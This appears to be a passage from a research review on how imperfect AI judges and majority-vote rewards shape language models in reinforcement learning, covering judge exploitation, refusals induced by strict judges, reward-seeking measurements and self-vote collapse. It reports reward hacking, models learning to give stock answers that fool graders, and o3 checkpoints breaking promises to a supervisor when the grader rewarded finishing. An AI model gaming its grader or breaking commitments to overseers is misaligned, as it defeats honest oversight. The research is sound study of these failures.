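Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the best ones of late 2026. The numbers, such as the step at which exploitation begins or the 0.04 limit on Wang's gains, depend on the training setup and shouldn't be applied to other setups. Wang's judges also gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning, which made them easier to fool than a frontier model with time to check the work.

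The basic process has appeared at several scales, though. Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation grew by nearly the same amount in models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy decline in a much more capable model. Kenton's experiment is probably the most relevant for a frontier developer, who might well use last year's model to judge this year's. Its results are also more hopeful than Wang's, because the policy improved substantially before it began to decline, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

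Zhou's limit on the gap suggests that a frontier model has little to exploit on questions it nearly always gets right. Developers have more to gain from training on questions it often gets wrong, where a mistake the judge accepts earns the largest advantage. It is unclear whether a frontier model would produce faulty patterns often enough to start the process, since Lyu and colleagues had to seed theirs.

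Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. They thought the models in their own study were not that capable. By 2026, an 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to do something similar to manipulating judges much stronger than itself.

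## Training experiments: what a model carries from its judge to new questions

A judge scores a model's answers during training, but the model later answers new questions without it. The lasting effect of the judge's errors therefore depends on which ones have become general habits in the model. The experiments with fixed judges mostly concerned wrong answers that a judge accepts. A judge can also reject right answers, and those errors can affect a much wider range of new questions.

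Yue and Vance measured both kinds of error in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, which reports 814 training runs. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps, usually on 750 questions, with a penalty that kept the policy close to the starting model. They tested the models on about 750 other questions.

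The graders included an answer key, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open models about the same size as the policies. The open judges had no reference answer and output a probability that each answer was correct. When the Qwen3.5 judge accepted every answer it scored above 0.5, it accepted many wrong ones, and its policies learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

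Strictness has a cost that doesn't depend on the judge's ability. If a judge accepts a share A of all answers, and a share c of them is correct, then

share of right answers rejected ≥ 1 − A ÷ c

PopQA is a set of questions about people, places and works, some famous and many obscure. For training, Yue and Vance chose questions about its most popular subjects, and Llama answered 83% of these correctly. A judge that accepts 35% of these answers has to reject at least 58% of the correct ones, however accurate the judge is.

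### Verdicts on single answers

Policies learned the wrong answers that their judges accepted, but mostly for the questions on which those answers had earned a reward. On training questions, judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

A cleaner test used an artificial grader that accepted a wrong answer if a hash, an arbitrary number computed from the text, fell in a fixed 35% of possible values. No policy could have found a pattern in these verdicts. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to training questions. It accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

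Correct verdicts hardly carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model following a simple rule. The untrained model wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least, as often as the trained policy abstained. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The grader's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions, depending on the grader. Training mostly taught the models to do in one attempt what they could already do by sampling 32 answers and taking a vote.

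The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Judge exploitation in earlier experiments probably also appeared on held-out questions because a model can add self-praise to any answer, whereas the wrong name of one city fits very few questions.

The penalty for moving away from the untrained model also limits how far these results apply. Without it, the accuracy of two Llama policies trained with a lenient judge fell from 75% to 39% on new questions. In another run without the penalty, a policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted that sentence.

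### Twelve answers about capitals

Seventeen of the PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, but the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers at the 35% threshold. After training, Yue and Vance tested Llama on 187 other questions about the capitals of former states, all of which it had answered correctly before training. It replied "I don't know" to 98% of them, but still answered 99% of the questions about present-day capitals that it had known.

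The judge rejected right answers that it considered likely to be correct, because at this threshold it accepted only answers it scored above 0.98. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic. Suppose a policy answers "Rome" seven times in a group of eight and "I don't know" once. If the judge rejects "Rome", only the refusal is rewarded, and GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.6.

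When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had previously declined to name. So training had mainly affected whether Llama answered, with much less effect on its ability to answer correctly.

Some of the loss came from strictness alone. With a grader that rejected right answers at random and made Llama abstain equally often, Llama lost about half of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance built a more lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key. It copied the Qwen judge's rejections, except on the twelve answers, where the researchers set the verdicts by hand. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Yue and Vance ran each version three times, and Llama lost far more capitals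 in every run with the rejections than in any run without them.

With a stricter grader, based on another judge, Llama refused to answer 31% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. Qwen was less sensitive, refusing 15%, 41% and 76%.

The policies often turned a partial tendency in the judge into something close to a rule. At the 35% threshold, the Gemma judge rejected 63% of Llama's right answers about former states, but the policies it trained refused 91%, including most of those Gemma would have accepted. The opposite happened with a more lenient OLMo judge, which rejected 44% of these answers and produced policies that refused only 7%. The rewards may partly explain this, because a policy can identify a question about a former state but has no access to the judge's verdict on a new answer.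 It therefore gets more reward by refusing the whole category once the judge accepts fewer than half of the answers in it. But Llama stopped answering most questions in the category after only four rejections out of twelve, which the rewards alone don't explain.

### Why ordinary tests miss the loss

Only 11 of the 750 test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama could answer, so a model could abstain on all 11 and raise its overall abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points. In the experiment with the twelve verdicts, policies abstained on 6% to 8% of test questions whether or not they still answered questions in this category.

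Large losses on some kinds of question can be offset by gains on others, so the totals may not show them. Policies trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies whose graders rejected right answers at random. The strict judges shifted refusals toward certain kinds of question without increasing the total.

The table shows how the main graders affected Llama on PopQA. True reward uses the same payoffs as training but takes correctness from the answer key or a separate check by Sonnet. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and "I don't know" earns 50. The untrained model scored 80.7.

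| Grader | True reward | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 81.0 | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 69.0 | under 1% | 61% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, accepts 35% | 67.6 | under 1% | 65% | 95% |
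| Llama's own vote | 82.9 | 7% | 20% | 11% |

A developer could easily prefer the Qwen judge's fourth-row threshold to the default of 0.5, because it cuts wrong answers by two-thirds and lowers true reward by less than a point. The first three columns of numbers don't show that the policy had stopped answering 42% of the questions in a category it knew. That figure is an average of five runs, which ranged from 10% to 68%, so she couldn't predict much about the next run from a single one.

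She could find the problem before training by having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counting rejections by kind of question. Yue and Vance used such a count to find a second category, questions that ask which country a place is in. Policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly at least 31 times out of 32. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

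An answer key can cause similar damage. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the key rejected more than a third of right answers because their wording didn't match its own. It did this on all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen policies learned to answer "I don't know" every time. When the researchers blocked refusals, those four were right on only 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model, so here the training had destroyed knowledge as well as teaching the policies to refuse.

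These experiments cover short factual questions and small models, and both lost categories come from PopQA. Yue and Vance tried one other task, learning when to refuse a request. The judges' rejections on that task didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it's unclear how common such losses are outside trivia.

### Why a panel of judges keeps the error

Taking a majority vote of several judges reduces errors that only a minority of them make, such as one judge's peculiarities, but strengthens errors that most of them make. If five judges each wrongly reject a fifth of right answers, and their errors are independent, the majority rejects only about 6%. But if each judge rejects four-fifths of the right answers in a category, the majority rejects 94%, even with independent errors.

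The judges also tended to reject the same right answers. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different laboratories at the 35% threshold. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When that judge accepted a right answer, at least two of the others rejected it 17% to 29% of the time. The pattern was weaker on the other two datasets but held for every judge. The policies' uncertainty doesn't explain these shared errors, since the judges also rejected more than a third of the right answers that a model had given 32 times out of 32.

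A majority vote of a five-judge panel with the same overall strictness rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers from Qwen and ten of the twelve from Llama. The trained policies refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. On ordinary answers, the panel separated right from wrong better than any of its members did, so here too a judge's general accuracy poorly predicted its effect in training.

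A panel might still help if the developer used its extra accuracy to make the judging less strict. When the panel was set to accept as many wrong answers as a single judge at a moderate threshold, it rejected only two and four of the twelve answers, while single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance didn't train any policies with this looser panel.

Models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models that failed the same mathematics problem often gave the same wrong answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A developer who picks judges from several companies may therefore get less variety than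 she expects, and a judge related to the policy may overrate it from the start.

### A model graded by its own earlier answers

Since so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader that knew nothing beyond what the model itself knew. Before training, they sampled 32 of the model's answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This is a majority-vote reward, but the votes were fixed in advance, so the model couldn't change them during training.

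Averaged over two models and three datasets, policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, give or take about one point. They refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of questions about the capitals of former states when they knew the answer. None of the 18 runs produced a policy that refused every question.

The vote worked badly in one of the six combinations. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Qwen was so overconfident that its answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. With 20 votes required, training rewarded many answers that were more likely to be wrong than right, and the policy scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 votes removed the gap. But finding the right threshold takes gold labels, and 100 labelled questions gave only a rough estimate, from 15 to 31 votes.

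Better graders still helped. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes. With a judge that could see the reference answer, the advantage was 3.1 points. The result is specific to learning when to abstain, where a model's own consistency is already a good guide.

Yue and Vance also tried leaving the judge's threshold at 0.5 and instead raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. They first removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would have cancelled the change. Llama then refused just 1% of the former-state capitals, but it answered 26% of new questions wrongly, compared with 3% under the strict threshold. Both error rates are based on the answer key alone, which overstates errors, and there were only one or two runs of each kind.

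### Learning to do what the grader rewards

A policy can also take on traits from its judge that have no obvious connection to the questions. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how traits pass to a policy through the judge's scores. In one set of tests with a Llama model, transfer was positive in 40 of 42 combinations.

A policy can do all of this by following a rule such as "refuse questions about former states", without representing its judge. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and then doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

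Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers compare this with a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Both goals led to the same behavior as long as the coin was at the right-hand end.

The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different synthetic documents rather than putting the beliefs in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding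 task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A large difference in how often they broke it would mean that their behaviour depended on what they believed the grader rewarded.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points in a training run. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training.

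| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it honest when the grader seemed to reward honesty, even though they also described a leadership that preferred finishing the task.

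A second test used harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of task, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When two other parties' preferences conflicted, behaviour changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to the documents in general. However, the trend varied by task, and all the checkpoints came from one training run.

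Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for versions that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the main result with Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The study was a project for a training course and doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking.

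These experiments measured how far behaviour changes when beliefs about the grader change, but not why. One model might treat reward as an end in itself, while another might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that could do well in training, and that there is no special reason to expect it to emerge over the others. The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have done so without any stated reasoning about the grader.

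The grader in these experiments is any automated process that scores a model, which may be a program that checks code, so the results are not specific to AI judges. They matter for AI judges because a reward-seeking model would have reason to look for outputs its judge wrongly accepts, whereas the small policies in earlier experiments could find them only by chance.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

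A trait can spread in training without earning any reward itself. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a friendly tone, and these answers earn a reward 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, only because the friendly answers happen to be more careful. If training made each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the friendly share would rise to about 23% after one round. In general,

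change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, which was associated with the trait. The equation tracked the trait over 2,000 GRPO updates.

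Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments (kinds of task, each with its own grader).

Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training updates. If she spends them all on one environment, a trick that works only there can gain from every update. If she divides them evenly among 100 environments, each local trick can gain from just 10, but a strategy that works everywhere can still gain from all 1,000. Even if the general strategy gained a tenth as much from each update, its total gain would be ten times that of any local trick.

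*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis using a mathematical toy model, reached a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

The same argument applies to useful general strategies, such as checking one's work or finding out what a user wants. By that argument, reward-seeking has an advantage over these strategies only if it starts out more common, or if it earns more reward because graders sometimes reward the wrong thing. The o3 measurements don't test the prediction either, because they compare earlier and later points in one run. A direct test would train some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, for the same length of time, then measure how much each copy's behaviour depends on its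 beliefs about the grader.

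## Training experiments: a model rewarded for agreeing with itself

A majority-vote reward needs no separate grader. It rewards every response whose final answer is the most common among the model's own samples. Usually, the votes change during training, because after each step of reinforcement learning they come from the updated model's answers to the next questions. Yue and Vance instead fixed a model's votes before training and got policies about as good as those trained with an answer key.

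### Early gains and later collapse

The first results showed large gains in accuracy. In *TTRL*, the majority vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before training and 85.2% after. Across three mathematics tests, the accuracy of the model's single answers rose from 35.3% to 65.0%, compared with 62.0% for a version trained on true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, caution that this comparison favours the *TTRL* model, which trained on the test questions themselves (without their answers), while the other version trained on different questions.

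Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, made a fairer comparison by training the same model on the same questions and basing the reward on either votes or true answers. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 answers to each. Their three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. They tested the models on competition papers kept out of training.

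On the MATH and AIME problems, training on votes matched the best results of training on true answers, at about twice the accuracy of the untrained model. On DAPO, the two methods performed similarly at first, but accuracy with votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while the vote reward jumped. By then, the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

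Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, pointed out that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to do this. After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples answered 0 too. The Morris–Shin model allows this kind of convention at r = 1, where agents can all choose 7 whatever their signals are.

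He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, searched for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the randomness of the samples, the batch size, the number of answers per question, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

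The researchers also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. One rewarded the probability of the whole response, which led to very short responses because every extra word lowers that probability. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty and led to repetitive text. Majority voting was among the slowest rewards to fail. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar sharp decline under majority voting for three Qwen models trained on MATH.

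A developer can't detect the collapse from the reward, which keeps rising, but can detect it with a small set of problems whose correct answers are known. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and found that accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same training step as accuracy on the other tests.

### The push on a single question

Looking at each question separately may explain both the gains and the collapse. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model draws three samples, answering A with probability p each time. An A earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples is also A, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². Likewise, a B earns the reward with probability 1 − p².

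Training changes the model's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A rewarded A raises them in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded B lowers them in proportion to p. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average push toward A:

p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p × [1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With GRPO's advantages the push is √2 times as large but otherwise the same. At p = 0.6 it is 0.048 toward A, and at p = 0.4 it is 0.048 toward B. It is strongest when the model gives its favourite answer about 79% of the time, and it shrinks as the model becomes certain. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the model moves toward whichever answer it already favours. For any number of answers, He and colleagues prove that if the same answer stays in the majority, its probability approaches 1.

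This can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven-tenths of its questions and 40% of the time on the rest. At first, a single answer is right 54% of the time. Once training has made the model always give its most common answer to each question, it is right 70% of the time. A majority vote over many answers from the original model would have been just as accurate, so by this account training can never do better than that vote.

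He and colleagues tested the account by training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward instead of votes. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training made its original answer more likely.

Two results don't fit the one-question formula. In *TTRL*, single answers after training were more accurate than the original 64-sample vote. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems for which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model then correctly answered two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training on one question evidently changes the answers to others, which the formula leaves out.

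### Why wrong votes can cancel out

A training step adds up the changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. Wilson and colleagues measured three models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, and found that a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question. The greater danger is that many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

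For five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues recorded how rewarding each response would change those parameters. They used this to calculate, from the same responses, the updates that votes and gold labels would each produce. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Two gold updates from different sets of questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because each question adds noise. After correcting for this noise, the cosine between the vote update and the gold update was 1.00 or 1.01 for every model, which is indistinguishable from 1.

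Accurate votes don't explain this. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that had at least one correct sample. On 82% of these, the combined update from all the votes still made the correct answer more likely.

To explain the result, the paper splits the vote update into a part that lies along the gold update and a sideways part. Let R be the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. For a batch of B questions, a share ε of which have a wrong majority,

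R² = ε × (s_e² ÷ s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) ÷ (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

s_e is the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong vote, and s_g is the typical size of one question's gold update. ρ_e is the average similarity in direction between the errors on different questions, and ρ_g is the same for the gold updates. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on questions where the majority was right.

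| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors are shared (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, while the gold updates share a direction and add up, so a larger batch makes the errors smaller relative to the gold updates. Errors that share a direction also add up, so a larger batch doesn't remove them. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the similarity between errors from wrong votes was at most 0.0006, no higher than with purely random rewards.

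Wilson and colleagues also tested the idea by flipping some gold labels at random. For comparison, they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
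| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random label flips make the average update smaller but don't change its direction. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the update is 60% as large. When the flips depend on response length, the same number of wrong labels trains the model to write shorter responses, and when 30% of labels are wrong, the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

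A fixed judge's bias toward self-praise is the same kind of shared error. Wilson and colleagues found that an ordinary learned reward model had a corrected cosine of 0.98, slightly but measurably below 1.

The comparison leaves out questions on which every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because gold labels produce no update on those questions. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions in the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch. Including them made the vote-based update larger but didn't measurably change its direction.

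They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with votes and, in a separate run, with gold labels on the same questions. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training with votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of them. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, and the model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other questions.

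Training with gold labels still worked better. On MATH-500, 64-sample votes were right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of training with votes, and 84.5% after 20 steps with gold labels. So updates that point in the same direction at each step can lead to different models. Doubling the batch size in the voting run didn't close the gap, and Wilson and colleagues don't know what caused it.

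### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that training was stable on 128 or fewer problems, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding's explanation also depends on shared parameters. Some parameters move all answers in the same direction, such as toward short answers or one particular number, and the votes on every question can strengthen that tendency.

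In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, A and B. Half the questions lean toward A and half toward B. Each question's log-odds are the sum of its own part and λ times a part shared by all the questions. If the model gives A with probability 62% on the first half and 38% on the second, the two halves push the shared part in opposite directions by 0.058 each.

If chance shifts every question slightly toward A, so that the two halves are at 65% and 40%, the first half pushes toward A by 0.067 and the second toward B by only 0.047. The net push is toward A, so the shift grows. If the halves had been at 88% and 12%, the same shift in log-odds would shrink, because the half that leans toward B would push harder. The switch from growing to shrinking comes at 79%, where the push on a single question is strongest.

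The outcome is therefore a race. If the questions pass 79% first, each keeps the answer it was leaning toward. If the shared tendency grows large enough before then, every question ends with the same answer. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to pass 79%. The shared tendency gets a push from every question, so it grows as fast per step with ten thousand questions as with ten. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

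N_c ≈ log(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × log(F* ÷ F₀))

δ is the size of the shared tendency that sampling noise creates at the start. F₀ is the push on a question at its starting probability, and F* is the push at 79%, about 0.096. λ is squared because it affects both how strongly the questions move the shared part and how strongly the shared part moves them.

For λ = 0.1 and questions that start at 62%, F* ÷ F₀ is 1.67, and its logarithm is 0.514. Since δ is hard to calculate exactly, Ding estimated the numerator from simulations and got 2.64. That gives

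N_c ≈ 2.64 ÷ (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 514

The simulations with these settings had a threshold of 536. These runs helped estimate the formula's numerator, so the close match is only weak evidence for the formula. The resemblance to He and colleagues' 512 is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ for the example. If the questions started at 73% instead of 62%, N_c would be about 4,600. Halving λ while keeping the 62% start would raise N_c to about 2,050.

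The formula did well across a wide range of simulations. At the start, the majority was right on 80% of questions. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50% because the model gave the same answer to every question. As λ fell from 0.28 to 0.035, the threshold rose from 60 to 5,750. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold only about doubled the threshold. When all questions started above 79%, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long.

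Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly on true answers, then on its own votes. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training questions, and all six collapsed with 512 or more.

A second version of the network had to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped. It therefore couldn't push all its answers to the same side, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a strong shared tendency, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared tendency caused the collapse in this network.

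Predicting which runs would collapse was harder. Forecasts based on measurements of the starting network were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that should have been almost safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The forecasts rely on the assumption that the coupling between questions stays constant, but in some networks it changed considerably during training.

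Ding tried to prevent the collapse with a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common. With a large enough bonus, the network stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had learned a different arbitrary rule that kept the answers balanced. A developer who only checks for one repeated answer could therefore miss a collapse.

### Which answer a question settles on

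A question can also settle on a wrong answer long before any general collapse. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how likely this is when two answers start close together. The first few votes depend heavily on chance. Once one answer has pulled ahead, the reward increases its lead. If each answer had its own separate parameter, the second most likely answer would win with a probability of

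P(Y > gap ÷ (σ√η))

where Y is a random number from the standard bell curve. The gap is the starting difference in log-odds between the two answers, η is the effective size of a training step, and σ measures the noise that builds up from the votes. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. With steps a quarter as large, the formula would give it about a 15% chance. Smaller steps therefore make a model more faithful to its starting preferences, which helps only if they are right.

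In a real network, training that makes the less popular answers rarer also changes the gap between the leading answers. Hwang and colleagues correct the formula for this by adding a shift to the gap. They calculate the shift from the starting model's gradients, which show how changing the parameters would affect each answer.

They tested the theory on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, training each on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. Before training, they simulated the vote on each question with the model's gradients frozen at their starting values and recorded the forecasts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average squared error of the forecasts was 0.117, compared with 0.183 for a statistical model fitted to the actual results. The formula was almost as accurate as the simulations with the correction, but much less accurate without it.

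A question counted as locked in when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In a group of runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and none later changed to another answer.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a model on up to 64 questions together. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, close to the forecast of 67%, compared with 83% when the questions didn't share parameters. The forecasts also closely matched how sharing parameters changed the frequency of each answer letter. This is the closest anyone has come to testing Ding's idea in pretrained language models, since it shows that training on one question can shift the answers to others in predictable directions. However, the answers were single letters with no written reasoning, and the experiments didn't test whether larger sets of questions lead to a general collapse.

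### From the first steps to collapse

Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes cancel out, while in Ding's model they can build up until every question gets the same answer. Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues measured updates over the first 20 steps. The collapse on DAPO began after 400 to 600 steps in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment and after about 1,000 steps in He and colleagues' most stable one.

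Wilson and colleagues' run already had a small shared error. The errors from votes at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates. If the cosine for votes stayed at 0.030, the total error would be only about 11% larger after nine steps than if the errors were unrelated, but more than five times as large after 1,000 steps.

Even so, a constant shared error of this size would remain small compared with the gold part of the updates, which adds up faster. For accuracy to collapse, the shared error would have to strengthen itself, as in Ding's model. The small error in the early steps is plausibly the start of that process, but nobody has measured the shared error in a language model from the first steps through to collapse. Wilson and colleagues stopped at step 26 and did not analyze a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's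 outputs after step 15. There is good experimental evidence for both the early agreement with gold updates and the later collapse, but the proposed link between them is still a conjecture.

Some of Shafayat and colleagues' other results fit Ding's theory. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, collapse came much later, and the model's accuracy was close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the whole set. This worked even when they selected the easy questions by how often the model agreed with itself, which doesn't require the true answers. Ding's formula predicts less risk when a model starts out more confident and when it has fewer questions. But votes on easy questions are also more often right, so the result doesn't show whether the confidence, the number of questions or the accuracy of the votes mattered.

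They also trained the model on just 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. For most problems, it settled on an answer that it gave consistently. It then stopped learning, and its accuracy did not collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suspect a large training set is more dangerous because the model keeps earning rewards for becoming more consistent on new questions.

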